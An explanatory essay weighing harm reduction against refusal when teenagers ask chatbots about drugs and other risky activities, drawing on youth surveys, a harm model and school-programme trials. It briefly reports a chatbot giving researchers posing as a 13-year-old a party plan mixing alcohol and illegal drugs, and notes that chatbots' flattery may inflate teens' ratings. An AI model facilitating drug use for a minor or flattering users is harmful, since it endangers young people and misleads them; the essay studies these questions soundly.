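# Harm reduction or refusal when teenagers ask AI about risky activities

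## What is harm reduction, and how can a chatbot respond to a risky question?

Teenagers ask chatbots about drugs, sex, and changing their bodies through steroids, extreme dieting or piercing. The company behind a chatbot can have it refuse such questions or give information that makes the activity less dangerous. Doctors, teachers and drug workers faced much the same choice long before chatbots existed. Some use harm reduction, which tries to make a risky activity less damaging without requiring the person to stop. Others use the abstinence-only approach, whose only message is not to do it.

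Suppose a 16-year-old is going to a party and asks a chatbot whether ecstasy and cocaine are dangerous together. The chatbot could reply in at least five ways.

| Kind of reply | What the 16-year-old reads |
|---|---|
| Bare refusal | The chatbot cannot discuss illegal drugs. Nothing follows. |
| Refusal with a referral | The same refusal, plus a helpline number or a suggestion to talk to a doctor or a trusted adult. |
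| Advice against, plus safety information | The safest choice is to take neither. The two together strain the heart more than either does alone. Chest pain, overheating, confusion or collapse means calling an ambulance at once. |
| Safety information alone | The same facts about the heart, the warning signs and the ambulance, with no view on whether to take the drugs. |
| Facilitation | How much to take and when, or how to get hold of it. |

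Safety information here means facts that lower the danger of an activity, such as warning signs, dangerous combinations and when to call for help. Facilitation means help that makes the activity easier, more likely or more intense. For example, Euronews (2025) reported that ChatGPT gave researchers posing as a 13-year-old boy an hour-by-hour party plan mixing alcohol with illegal drugs.

Some facts are useful only for safety. Heward, Yule and Jackson (2024), in *How Should Harm Reduction Strategies Differ for Adolescents and Adults?*, report that 77% of fatal overdoses among US adolescents in 2021 involved fentanyl, a very strong opioid, and that many of those who died had meant to take something else. A warning that a pill may not contain what the seller claims could matter a great deal to someone about to swallow it, and it doesn't help anyone get a stronger high.

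### Where the two approaches came from

Harm reduction grew out of the AIDS epidemic. *School-based harm reduction with adolescents*, a pilot study of a drug education course, dates the theory to the discovery of the disease in 1981. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, passes between people who share needles, so health workers began handing out sterile syringes, often in exchange for used ones. This cuts off one route of infection without requiring people to stop injecting. Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, follows the same principle because it aims to keep people alive after they have taken the drug.

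In the definition that Heward and colleagues quote from Harm Reduction International, an advocacy and research organisation, the main goal of harm reduction is to lessen the damage that drug use does to people's health, social lives and finances. The US government's substance abuse agency adds that harm reduction neither requires nor discourages abstinence. Another version of the international definition, which Winer, Yule and colleagues (2022) quote in *Addressing adolescent substance use with a public health prevention framework*, also includes the damage that drug policies and laws do. Under that wider definition, whoever writes a rule against discussing drugs has to consider the consequences of the rule itself.

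The abstinence-only approach has a longer history in religious and temperance teaching, but its best-known modern forms are American. In the 1980s, First Lady Nancy Reagan led an anti-drug campaign with the slogan "Just Say No". A 1996 federal law funded sex education programmes that taught abstinence outside marriage as the expected standard for school-age children. Supporters reason that a teenager who never takes a drug cannot overdose on it, and that an adult who explains how to take it less dangerously may seem to be giving permission.

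Supporters of harm reduction generally agree that teenagers are better off not using drugs or alcohol. Heward and colleagues, who want naloxone and sterile syringes available to adolescents who use opioids, also write that young people develop best when they abstain from all substances. The disagreement is over what to tell teenagers who won't abstain. According to figures they cite, 51.9% of US 12th-graders (mostly 17 and 18 years old) had drunk alcohol in the past year in 2022, although no state lets shops sell it to anyone under 21. The figure for illicit drugs was 32.6%, or 8% excluding cannabis. Advice to abstain therefore matches what most people that age already do about ecstasy or cocaine, but about half of them drink, so an approach that suits one substance may suit another badly.

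Harm reduction has mostly served adults. *School-based harm reduction with adolescents* reports that it has rarely shaped drug education for teenagers. The *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society guidelines for harm reduction* describe services for young people as rare, which leaves a gap between the age when people start using drugs and the age when a service will see them. A chatbot that answers a 16-year-old's question about drugs is serving someone in that gap, whether or not its makers intended it to. In *Harm reduction calls to action from young people who use drugs*, young people from the streets of Vancouver and Lisbon reject abstinence-based prevention and ask for accurate information about the risks and benefits of different drugs. Because they already use drugs, they cannot represent a class where most pupils do not use them.

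The definition of harm reduction isn't limited to injecting or to opioids, and Winer and colleagues argue that the principles can apply to any substance and any age group. People have since extended the idea to sex, where condoms serve roughly the same purpose as clean needles do for drugs, and to steroids and other kinds of self-modification, meaning deliberate changes to one's own body. How well it works for each new use has to be judged from evidence about that use.

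### Why "refusal or harm reduction" is too coarse

Some of the distinctions in the table matter more than the one between refusal and harm reduction. People often argue about chatbots as if those were the only two options, which leaves out most of the table's distinctions.

Advice against an activity is compatible with safety information about it. Heward and colleagues tell clinicians to say clearly that abstinence is safest and also to give information that fits the patient's own goals. A chatbot can do both in four sentences. Professionals disagree about how much weight each part should carry for a minor, but few would see the two as contradictory.

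A bare refusal also differs from the abstinence-only approach. A teacher running an abstinence programme explains what the drug does, why waiting is wiser and how to turn down a friend. A chatbot that declines to discuss the subject explains none of this. The 16-year-old learns that the topic is off limits, which they probably knew, but not whether the combination is dangerous. Studies showing that abstinence programmes work, or that they fail, therefore do not directly apply to refusals.

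Much of the evidence for harm reduction concerns supplies, such as syringes and naloxone, that a person hands over, often with some conversation. Sterile syringes reduce infection whatever the user believes about them. A chatbot can offer only advice, which works only if readers understand it, believe it and remember it when they need it. The strong record of needle exchange therefore lends limited support to written advice about mixing drugs.

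Critics who object to harm reduction often have facilitation in mind, which its defenders mostly do not mean. Facilitation is hard to separate from safety information. "These two are dangerous together" is safety information, but a determined reader can use a list of dangerous combinations to see which ones are not on it. Knowing how long a drug takes to act can stop someone from taking a second pill too soon, and it can also help someone plan an evening of drug use. A rule that sorts replies by topic can't separate these uses, because the topic is the same in both. The rule has to be based on how specific the answer is and what the asker could do with it.

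A single conversation can also include several of the responses in the table. The 16-year-old may get a warning about the combination and then ask how much would be all right. A chatbot can answer the first question and decline the second while repeating the emergency advice, so the exchange as a whole is neither a refusal nor a full answer. The same opening question could also come from someone planning to take both drugs on Saturday, someone who took them an hour ago, or someone frightened for a friend. A referral to a doctor next week may help the planner, but it does nothing for the other two.

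### How many teenagers ask chatbots about sensitive matters?

The best figures concern mental health. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey by the research organisation RAND of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, in a sample designed to be nationally representative. Of these, 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice or help when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed, equivalent to about 8.2 million people nationwide. Among those who had, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 91.7% rated the advice somewhat or very helpful, though the researchers warn that chatbots' tendency to flatter users may have influenced these ratings.

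The figure in the team's previous survey was 13.1%. According to RAND's announcement, *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), the two surveys were a year apart, but the first ran in February and March 2025 (McBain, Bozick and colleagues, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, 2025), so the gap was closer to nine months. The question wording also changed slightly.

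Both totals include young adults, who use chatbots this way more than teenagers do. Among 18- to 21-year-olds, the share rose only from 22.2% to 24.1%. Excluding them from both totals gives roughly 8% for 12- to 17-year-olds in the first survey and 16% in the second. These estimates are rough because the first survey reached only 147 people over 17, but they suggest that most of the growth came from minors.

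In the later survey, 63.3% of those who had sought such advice had told nobody, while 28.0% had told a friend and 16.4% a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or doctor. Most therefore had no adult who knew about the chatbot's reply and could correct or add to it. They may still have talked to someone about the same topic without mentioning the chatbot. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026), a Google-sponsored survey of about 2,850 chatbot users aged 13 to 17 in the United States, Brazil and France, found that more than half in each country had also asked parents or peers about the same topics. About three-quarters of the American and French teenagers in that survey described a chatbot they often used as nonjudgmental, which may be part of why they use it.

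Thorn, a US organisation that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,003 minors aged 9 to 17 in late 2025. In *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), 26% of those who had used a chatbot had looked for information or advice about puberty or sexual health. That is 18% of all the minors surveyed, according to Thorn's *Young people are turning to AI after online harm* (2026). These figures don't show how many asked about risky sex, because the survey question covered both a ten-year-old wondering about body hair and a seventeen-year-old who needs emergency contraception. Thorn also drew on panels of volunteers and recruited every child through a parent or caregiver, so teenagers with the most to hide from their parents are probably the least likely to be in the sample.

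Questions about the body in general are even more common. In March 2026, the polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 for Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026). Among those who used AI, 57% had used it to get information or advice about their health or body, rising to 75% among 16- and 17-year-olds. "AI" included the summaries that appear above search results, and "health or body" could mean acne or a sprained ankle as well as steroids. When asked where they would turn first with such a question, 73% of all the children chose a trusted adult and 12% chose a chatbot. Among daily AI users, 52% chose a trusted adult and 27% chose a chatbot.

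No published survey seems to have asked under-18s whether they use AI for information about drugs. The questionnaire from the Digital Wellness Lab, where Bickham's team works, lists physical health, mental health and relationships among its advice topics, but doesn't name drugs or sex. *Use of Generative AI for Substance-Related Information Among Young Adults* (Triguero Roura and Mauro, 2026) provides the nearest figure, from a survey of 995 Americans aged 18 to 29 in April 2026. It found that 32.3% had used generative AI for information about drugs or alcohol, while 57.5% had searched Google for it. The share who had used AI was about the same among those aged 18 to 23 and those aged 24 to 29. Applying that figure to 16-year-olds would be a guess, and the sample came from a paid online panel, whose members probably use AI more than most people do.

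Of the adults who had consulted AI about drugs or alcohol, 92.8% had asked about consequences such as risks, which is also the 16-year-old's question. Almost half (48.6%) had also asked for specifics about a substance, a category that includes dosage. In answering such questions, a chatbot can move from giving safety information to facilitation.

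## When does answering lead to less harm than refusing?

A reply about ecstasy and cocaine can affect whether the 16-year-old takes them, how much they take and how dangerous the night is if they do. Robert MacCoun, a public policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, separated these three effects in *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998). Prevalence reduction means getting fewer people to engage in the activity. Quantity reduction means getting those who engage in it to do so less often or less heavily. The third strategy makes the activity less damaging when it happens, which is harm reduction in the narrow sense. MacCoun also calls it micro-harm reduction, since all three strategies can lower the total. In *Moral Outrage and Opposition to Harm Reduction* (2012), he combines them in a formula:

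total harm = average harm per use × number of users × amount each one uses

The result is then summed across types of harm, such as damage to health and to public safety. Because the terms multiply, a rise in one can cancel a fall in another. The Institute of Medicine's *Clearing the Smoke* (2001), a US report on tobacco products that uses nearly the same formula, warns that the terms also affect each other. If an activity seems less harmful, more people may start, fewer may stop, and some who had stopped may resume.

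The number of drug users alone can be a misleading measure of harm. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* contrasts two users. One is a pregnant woman recovering from addiction who relapses and injects heroin with an HIV-contaminated needle. The other is an employed, emotionally stable adult without dependents who uses marijuana. Each adds one to the count, but the likely harm is very different.

### The condition for answering

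To compare two replies, the formula can be reduced to two terms. If "an act" means a whole episode, such as one night out, the amount someone takes is already part of how harmful that act is. Answering then leads to less harm when:

(share who act after an answer × harm per act after an answer) < (share who act after a refusal × harm per act after a refusal)

An answer can lead more people to act and still reduce total harm if it lowers the harm per act enough. If it cuts the harm per act by a fraction r, the number of people who act can grow by a fraction of up to r ÷ (1 − r) before total harm is as high as it would be after a refusal.

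| Cut in harm per act | Largest rise in the number who act before answering does more harm |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 5% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% (twice as many) |
| 90% | 900% (ten times as many) |

Tobacco provides examples near both ends of this table. Snus, a moist oral tobacco common in Norway and Sweden, is far less dangerous than smoking. *Relative Risk Perceptions between Snus and Cigarettes in a Snus-Prevalent Society*, a Norwegian study, cites a modelling estimate that 14 to 25 ex-smokers would have to take up snus to cancel the health gain from one smoker switching to it. Filter and low-tar cigarettes are near the other end. According to the Institute of Medicine, they led more people to smoke and smokers to smoke more each day, so two terms of the formula rose while the third fell by less than people had hoped.

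### Determined and curious askers

The same answer can help one group of teenagers and harm another. The numbers in this example are invented and don't describe any real drug. Imagine 100 determined askers, who have more or less decided to go ahead, and 100 curious askers, most of whom would never do it. Anyone who goes ahead has a 5% chance of injury after a refusal and a 4% chance after an answer, but a few more people in each group go ahead after an answer.

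| | After a refusal | After an answer | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 determined askers | 60 act at 5% risk: 3.0 expected injuries | 66 act at 4% risk: 2.64 expected injuries | 75 act |
| 100 curious askers | 10 act at 5% risk: 0.5 expected injuries | 15 act at 4% risk: 0.6 expected injuries | 12.5 act |

Answering is better for the determined group and refusing is better for the curious one. The number of people tempted is almost the same, six in one group and five in the other. But of the people who would have acted anyway, answering makes 60 safer in the determined group and only ten in the curious group.

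A chatbot often can't tell whether an asker is determined or curious, so it needs one policy for both. For every 100 askers, answering prevents 0.36 injuries if all of them are determined and causes 0.1 extra injuries if all are curious. Answering and refusing lead to the same number of injuries when about 22% of askers are determined, and answering leads to fewer when the share is higher.

That threshold depends heavily on how much the answer lowers the risk. If it lowered the risk only from 5% to 4.5%, about 85% of askers would have to be determined to go ahead anyway for answering to do less harm than refusing. If it halved the risk to 2.5%, answering would be better for both groups, whatever the mixture. A vague answer that tempts people without making them much safer can therefore be worse than either a refusal or a good answer.

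The wording of a question also gives some evidence about the asker. A reply can't stop someone who took both drugs an hour ago, so safety information is better than a refusal if it lowers the risk at all. The same is true for someone whose friend has just collapsed. A question about what a drug feels like is more likely to come from a curious teenager, though one determined to take the drug might ask it too.

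Public health campaigns face a similar split. The Norwegian study found that people who had never smoked overestimated the danger of snus more than smokers did. Correcting the mistake could help smokers switch, but it might also remove a reason for people who have never smoked to avoid snus. In *Harm Reduction*, Cawley and Dragone (2023) built an economic model of what happens when a less harmful substitute for an addictive product appears, such as e-cigarettes for cigarettes. They show that supporters and opponents can each be right, depending on how enjoyable and addictive the substitute is and how well it replaces the original. The model doesn't predict how teenagers will respond to a chatbot, because safety information is not an addictive product, but it does support treating existing users and abstainers separately.

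### Risk compensation

The extra people who act in the example reflect a common worry about harm reduction called risk compensation, in which people take more risk because an activity seems safer. Much of the early debate was about cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied US safety standards for features such as seat belts and concluded that more dangerous driving had cancelled out their benefits. *Give PrEP a chance*, a critique of how HIV researchers use the concept, notes that later work proved his results wrong. The Institute of Medicine agrees, reporting that drivers of safer cars speed more but that deaths and injuries still fall overall. In one study it cites, air bags reduced road deaths by 13.8% to 26.1%, even though deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car rose.

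Risk homeostasis, a stronger theory than ordinary risk compensation, holds that people try to keep the risk they perceive at a preferred level, so they cancel any gain in safety by taking more risk. If that were strictly true and people judged risks accurately, safety information could never reduce injuries. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, which distinguishes the two theories, found that people came closer to someone wearing a mask but that the compensation was at best partial.

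In the worked example, risk compensation can raise the number who act from 60 to 66, and it can also make each act more dangerous than the advice alone would suggest. If reassured teenagers take a second pill, for example, the risk rises from 4% back towards 5%. The estimate of risk after an answer therefore has to be based on what people do after reading it. The Institute of Medicine similarly criticises engineers, who tend to overestimate the benefit of safety devices because they ignore changes in behaviour.

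Some kinds of safety information seem less likely than others to lead people to take more risks. The Institute of Medicine quotes a traffic researcher, Evans, who found no measurable change in driving when a safety measure was largely invisible to drivers, or when it affected only the outcome of a crash, not its likelihood. Better brakes, by contrast, can lead drivers to go faster and follow more closely. Knowing when to call an ambulance is like a guard rail, because it helps only after something has gone wrong. Telling a teenager that a drug is fairly safe if taken a certain way is closer to better brakes. The analogy is loose, since a teenager can see the advice about ambulances and might find it reassuring, but it gives a reason to expect different sentences in the same reply to have different effects.

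Accurate information can also make an activity seem more dangerous. If the 16-year-old didn't know that the combination was dangerous, the warning may put them off. Fewer teenagers would then act, and those who did would come to less harm on average, so answering would be better than refusing for both determined and curious askers. Risk compensation is a concern only when the answer makes the activity seem safer overall.

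An answer could also affect behaviour by changing what people think is acceptable. Researchers who surveyed more than 1,000 Americans wrote in Scientific American that some people object morally to an activity because of the harm it causes, and that making it safer can make it more acceptable to them. They studied opinions, and a teenager who disapproves of a drug slightly less may still not take it.

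Another possibility is disinhibition, which *Give PrEP a chance* distinguishes from risk compensation. A drunk person may take risks because they no longer care about them, even if they don't think the activity is any safer. A teenager may read advice while sober but need it when drunk, so disinhibition could make the advice less protective even if the advice hadn't tempted anyone to take the risk.

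MacCoun concluded in 2012 that many programmes, including syringe exchange and safer-sex education, reduce harm without increasing risky behaviour enough to cancel the benefit. He found the evidence for tobacco less consistent. Those programmes mostly worked in person, so the finding applies only partly to a chatbot's written advice.

### If teenagers look elsewhere after a refusal

The 5% risk after a refusal applies if people act on what they already know. Some will instead ask a friend, a forum or another chatbot, which is called displacement. Suppose half of those who go ahead after a refusal find another source first. If that source is as good as the chatbot's answer, their risk is 4% while the other half's stays at 5%, so the average is 4.5%. If the source is bad enough to raise their risk to 8%, the average is 6.5%.

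| Expected injuries per 100 askers | Determined | Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answers | 2.64 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot refuses, and half of those who act find an equally good source | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| Chatbot refuses, and half of those who act find a source with 8% risk | 3.9 | 0.65 |

Refusing is easier to defend on subjects where teenagers can readily find sound advice elsewhere than on subjects where most of what they will find is wrong. When the other advice is good, refusing does very little harm to the determined group, and about 71% of askers would have to be determined for answering to be better overall. Answering is better even for the curious group when the other advice is bad.

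These figures are based on the assumption that the other source informs people without tempting anyone, so the number who act stays the same. If an equally good source tempted as many people as the chatbot's answer does, the threshold would return to about 22%, and the choice between refusing and answering would matter half as much. A source that encourages drug use would make refusing look worse again. Finding out how often teenagers go elsewhere, and what they find there, requires evidence on displacement.

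### What the calculation leaves out

The example covers a single night. In Cawley and Dragone's model, each use of an addictive product adds to a stock of past use, which makes further use more attractive and does further damage to health. A curious teenager who tries something once because an answer made it seem manageable may go on to use it for years, but the calculation would count only the first occasion. It can also err in the other direction, because it leaves out the later years of a determined user who avoids an overdose at 16 and may have stopped using by 20.

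Answers can also affect people who never asked. *Impact of Male Circumcision on the HIV Epidemic in Papua New Guinea* models a similar effect in a country where many men have foreskin cuts that stop short of full circumcision. It estimates that circumcising 30% of uncut men would prevent 11,200 HIV infections between 2012 and 2032. If condom use then fell by ten percentage points among the newly circumcised men, the benefit would shrink by about a tenth. But if it fell that much among all men with any kind of foreskin cut, there would be 4,120 more infections than without the programme. A teenager who posts a chatbot's reassuring answer in a group chat could spread false confidence in a similar way, although a warning can also spread.

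An average can hide rare but severe outcomes. Suppose the answer reduces minor injuries in the determined group but doesn't change a small risk of sudden death. Expected injuries fall by 12%, from 3.0 to 2.64, but expected deaths rise by 10% because 66 people do the activity instead of 60. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many injuries a death should count for. A study of a few thousand teenagers may also be too small to detect such rare deaths, so it could correctly report fewer injuries and miss the increase in deaths.

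Whether answering leads to less harm than refusing can depend on which harms are counted. *Harm Reduction: A Misnomer* argues that harm reduction programmes address only some harms. Supervised injection sites, for example, reduce overdose deaths and infections but not the harm of addiction itself or the suffering of users' families. A successful abstinence programme would arguably reduce more of the total harm. The same criticism applies to refusals, since a company might count the injuries that follow its chatbot's answers but not those that follow its refusals. Some people would oppose helping a minor with a risky activity even if it reduced every kind of harm, and counting harms cannot answer that moral objection.

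The example also leaves out replies that combine safety information with advice against the activity. If that advice exactly offset the temptation created by the safety information, 60 determined askers and ten curious ones would go ahead, each at 4% risk. The expected injuries would be 2.4 among the determined and 0.4 among the curious, fewer in both groups than after a refusal or a plain answer. Even if the advice only partly offset the temptation, the combined reply would still do less harm among the curious than a refusal, as long as no more than 12 of them went ahead. The combined reply could fail if teenagers skip the warning as a formality, or if the warning makes them distrust the facts that follow.

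### What the evidence has to supply

The Institute of Medicine concludes that theory alone usually can't show in advance whether a measure will reduce total harm. To find out whether a chatbot's answers lead to less harm than refusals, researchers would need to know how many teenagers do the risky activity after a refusal and after each kind of answer. The clearest test would assign replies at random, since teenagers who seek out detailed answers probably differ from those who don't. Researchers would also need to measure the risk each time a teenager who has read the reply does the activity, counting deaths and other severe outcomes separately from minor injuries.

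A study comparing answering with refusing would have to break down its results by how likely teenagers already were to do the activity when they asked, and combine them with an estimate of how many determined and curious teenagers ask each kind of question. For refusals, it would need to include what teenagers did next and how good their other sources were. It would also have to follow teenagers for months or years to identify those who start because of an answer and continue.

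When the figures are uncertain, someone has to decide which mistake is worse. For tobacco, the Institute of Medicine considers it worse to accept a product that doesn't reduce harm than to reject one that does. Applied to chatbots, that rule would favour refusing until there was good evidence for answering. It suits questions from curious teenagers better than those from someone who has already taken a drug, because refusing them by mistake could mean that nobody calls an ambulance.

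## Does harm reduction work for adolescent alcohol and drug use?

Most of the evidence on harm reduction for teenagers comes from school lessons about alcohol. In three large studies in Australia and the UK, pupils who learned how to make drinking less dangerous were less likely to drink heavily than pupils who had ordinary alcohol lessons. Two of the three also found fewer harms, such as hangovers and fights. There is much less evidence on illegal drugs, and most studies of parents who give their children alcohol are evidence against harm reduction.

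### Abstinence lessons

The best-known abstinence programme in American schools is D.A.R.E. (Drug Abuse Resistance Education), which began in 1983 and sends police officers into classrooms. Ennett, Tobler and colleagues (1994) combined eight rigorous evaluations of it in *How effective is drug abuse resistance education?* They measured its effect as the gap between two groups divided by the normal spread of scores. By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small. D.A.R.E.'s short-term effect on drug use averaged 0.06, with a range of 0.00 to 0.11. An effect of 0.06 means that the average D.A.R.E. pupil does better than roughly 52% of pupils who never took the course, compared with 50% if the course had no effect.

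Four of those eight evaluations were annual reports written for D.A.R.E. agencies, but later reviews reached much the same conclusion. West and O'Neal's *Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited* (2004) pooled the studies again. Barry, a physician who appraised their review, concluded from it that D.A.R.E. doesn't prevent the use of alcohol, tobacco or illicit drugs. He also noted that they described no search for unpublished studies. Including those studies probably wouldn't have made D.A.R.E. look more effective, since unpublished results are usually disappointing. Pan and Bai's *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (2009) covered 20 studies and found an effect on drug use that was "less than small" and didn't vary from study to study.

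These results do not show that telling teenagers to abstain always fails, and the format of the lessons may matter as much as the message. Ennett and colleagues found much larger effects for programmes that taught social skills through interactive lessons, whereas the original D.A.R.E. relied heavily on lecturing. *Harm minimization in school drug education* (McBride, Farringdon and colleagues, 2004), which favours harm reduction, cites classroom programmes that aimed only at preventing or delaying alcohol use and cut consumption by up to 35.7%. One abstinence-based course reduced alcohol-related harm by 11% among teenagers who drank without adult supervision.

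Abstinence lessons seem to work less well for pupils who already drink. McBride and colleagues describe Project Northlands, an American programme that reduced drinking overall after three years of work inside and outside the classroom, but had no significant effect on pupils who were already drinking when it started. Those pupils are the closest match in these studies to the determined askers in the worked example.

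D.A.R.E. has since replaced its curriculum with a more interactive one called *keepin' it REAL*. Hansen, Beamon and colleagues evaluated it under a contract with D.A.R.E. America in *D.A.R.E./keepin' it REAL elementary curriculum* (2023) and found that it deterred 10- and 11-year-olds from starting to drink or vape. They had no real control group, so they used an algorithm and data from 25 older studies to predict how a child similar to each pupil would have changed without the lessons. Only 24.3% of the 6,122 pupils who took the first survey completed a usable one a year later, partly because of the pandemic. If pupils who had started drinking were less likely to complete the second survey, the programme would look more effective than it was.

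About 40% of Brazilian schools use PROERD, the country's counterpart to D.A.R.E., which has done worse than D.A.R.E. itself. *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program* reports that pupils who took it had no better drug outcomes than a control group. The seventh-grade lessons seemed to make pupils more likely to accept marijuana if offered it.

### Lessons in safer drinking

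The School Health and Alcohol Harm Reduction Project (SHAHRP) taught pupils in Perth, Western Australia, at age 13 and again at 14. The pupils learned facts about alcohol, discussed drinking situations they had suggested and practised ways to avoid harm. Abstaining was one option but not the only goal. McBride and colleagues followed about 2,300 pupils at 14 schools for 32 months. They assigned the schools at random, except that one school due to teach the lessons chose to join the comparison group.

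A second Australian programme, Drug Education in Victorian Schools (DEVS), gave pupils 18 lessons over two years and covered illegal drugs as well as alcohol. *Alcohol prevention for school students* reports on drinking among pupils at 21 randomly assigned schools when they were 15 or 16, more than a year after the lessons ended.

The largest trial took place at 105 schools in Northern Ireland and Scotland. In *Steps Towards Alcohol Misuse Prevention Programme (STAMPP)*, McKay, Agus and colleagues (2018) adapted the SHAHRP lessons and added an evening session for parents. Pupils were 11 or 12 when the trial began. Only 9% of eligible parents in Northern Ireland and 2.5% in Scotland attended, so any effect probably came mainly from the classroom lessons.

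| Programme and time since the start | Heavy or risky drinking | Harm from pupils' own drinking |
|---|---|---|
| SHAHRP, 8 months | 25.7% lower | 32.7% lower |
| SHAHRP, 20 months | 33.8% lower | 16.7% lower |
| SHAHRP, 32 months | 4.2% lower | 22.9% lower |
| DEVS, 33 months (drinkers only) | 38.8%, against 51.3% in comparison schools | 2.9 harms in the past year, against 5.4 |
| STAMPP, 33 months | 17%, against 26% in comparison schools | No significant difference |

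Each study defined heavy drinking differently, so the percentages can't be compared across rows. But in each study, pupils who took the lessons drank more safely than those who didn't. In STAMPP, their odds of a heavy drinking session in the past month were 40% lower.

SHAHRP and STAMPP had different results for harm. By the end of SHAHRP, the two groups were almost equally likely to drink at risky levels, but the pupils who had taken the lessons still reported 22.9% less harm. In MacCoun's terms, most of the reduction in quantity had gone, but each drinking occasion seemed to do less damage. STAMPP found much less heavy drinking but no clear reduction in harm. Its best estimate was 8% fewer harms, with a plausible range from 22% fewer to 5% more, so a modest benefit is possible. About 63% of STAMPP pupils reported no harm, so there was little for the lessons to prevent, and McKay and colleagues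 suggest that an effect might appear when the pupils are older.

STAMPP deserves the most weight because it was the largest trial and randomised every school. The evidence that these lessons reduce heavy drinking is therefore fairly good, but there is weaker evidence that they make drinking itself less dangerous. The reduction in heavy drinking disappeared in one deliberately harsh analysis, in which McKay and colleagues assumed that every missing pupil who had taken the lessons was drinking heavily and that no missing pupil in the comparison schools was.

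Missing pupils are a bigger problem in the Australian studies. DEVS lost 44.7% of its pupils by the final survey, and 35.3% of those eligible had never joined because they or their parents didn't return a consent form. SHAHRP lost 24.1%, and those who left had drunk more riskily than those who stayed. The lessons may work less well for the teenagers in most danger. All three studies also relied on pupils' own reports, and after weeks of lessons on the dangers of alcohol, pupils may be reluctant to admit to a binge.

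None of the studies found that teaching safer drinking led more pupils to drink. At the end of SHAHRP, 14.6% of pupils who took the lessons were non-drinkers, compared with 9.3% of those who didn't. In DEVS, 51.9% of pupils in the programme schools had drunk at least one full drink in the past year, compared with 55.4% in the comparison schools. The DEVS difference could easily be due to chance, and the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate increase in drinking.

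SHAHRP also helped some of the pupils whom abstinence programmes tend to miss. In *Early unsupervised drinking*, McBride, Farringdon and colleagues separately analysed pupils who were already drinking without adults present when the study began. After both rounds of lessons, these pupils had 18.4% less alcohol-related harm than similar pupils in the comparison schools, and 17 months later the difference was 19.4%.

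These studies provide limited evidence about chatbots for two reasons. The comparison schools taught their own alcohol lessons, and some in SHAHRP used harm reduction materials, so the studies did not compare safety information with a refusal to discuss alcohol. The programmes also involved trained teachers, class discussion and weeks of practice, which is much more than a chatbot provides by answering one question. Even SHAHRP's effect on risky drinking had mostly worn off 17 months after the last lesson.

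### The Safety First pilot

Safety First is a course that applies harm reduction to drugs in general. The Drug Policy Alliance, an American organisation that campaigns for less punitive drug laws, wrote it and trained the teachers. *School-based harm reduction with adolescents* describes a trial of the course with 701 ninth-graders, most of them 14 or 15, at one school in New York and five in San Francisco. They answered a survey, took up to 14 lessons over a semester and then answered the survey again.

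The pupils' knowledge improved substantially. The share who could describe how to recognise an opioid overdose rose from 1.0% to 41.7%, though more than half still couldn't do so after a course on drug safety. The share who could define harm reduction rose from 35.6% to 80.3%. The share who could say what abstinence meant also rose, from 25.9% to 62.0%, so the course hadn't obscured that option.

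Some answers got worse after the course. Pupils were more inclined to agree that alcohol helps people deal with uncomfortable feelings. They also agreed slightly more with a mistaken statement about drinking water while on ecstasy, though that change may have been due to chance. The pilot's author recommends that the developers review how they teach both subjects. A lesson can leave pupils with a misunderstanding about ecstasy even when average scores rise, and that kind of error could hurt the 16-year-old going to the party.

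The pupils reported using less marijuana, alcohol and prescription drugs at the end of the semester. Drinking usually rises at this age, as it did in both SHAHRP groups, so a fall would be impressive if the course caused it. But the pilot had no comparison group, so pupils might have changed for other reasons or become more careful about what they admitted. No one checked whether they kept the knowledge or used it in an emergency. Results also varied more by school than by any other characteristic the researcher examined, probably because some teachers taught the course better than others.

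The pilot therefore shows that ninth-graders can learn safety information about drugs. It can't show that the information keeps them safer.

### When parents supply the alcohol

Some parents give their teenagers alcohol at home, hoping that they will learn to drink sensibly. Mattick (2018) tested this in a study of Australian families published in The Lancet Public Health. *Parental provision of alcohol to teenagers does not reduce risks* (2018), a news summary from Connections, reports that the study followed 1,927 teenagers aged 12 to 18 and their parents for six years and found no protective effect compared with giving no alcohol. Teenagers whose parents supplied alcohol were also more likely to get it from other people.

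Smaller amounts seem to carry some risk too. *Australian parents' attitudes, perceptions and supply of alcohol to adolescents* cites research linking even sips of alcohol from parents to more binge drinking and alcohol-related harm, with higher risks for full drinks.

In 2011, McMorris, Catalano and colleagues tested whether supervised drinking works better in a society that accepts it. They compared teenagers in the Australian state of Victoria, where policy favoured harm reduction, with teenagers in Washington State, where it favoured abstinence. In both places, those who had drunk under adult supervision went on to have more alcohol-related problems.

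Other studies are less discouraging. *Does the social context of early alcohol use affect alcohol-related harms* used data on 10,968 people born in Britain in 1970. Drinking with their parents at 16 made alcohol problems at 30 neither more nor less likely, while drinking with other teenagers was linked to more problems. An English school survey, *Teenage drinking, alcohol availability and pricing*, compared teenagers who drank equally often. Among those who drank less than once a month, 10.6% had been involved in violence while drunk, compared with 6.1% of those whose parents provided alcohol. This difference disappeared among the most frequent binge drinkers.

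The studies disagree partly because they make different comparisons. Parental supply looks risky compared with no supply, but less risky compared with supply from friends or strangers. Mattick's study found the greatest risks among teenagers who got alcohol from people other than their parents. A parent who could be sure that a teenager would otherwise drink with friends might reduce the danger by providing a few drinks at home. But parental supply tends to add to other sources rather than replace them, so this is unlikely to help most families.

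All of these studies are observational. Parents may supply alcohol because their teenager already drinks, or they may be more lenient in other ways that lead to drinking. Researchers can adjust for the differences they measured, but they probably didn't measure all of them. Still, the evidence is consistent enough that no one can confidently claim that supplying alcohol protects teenagers.

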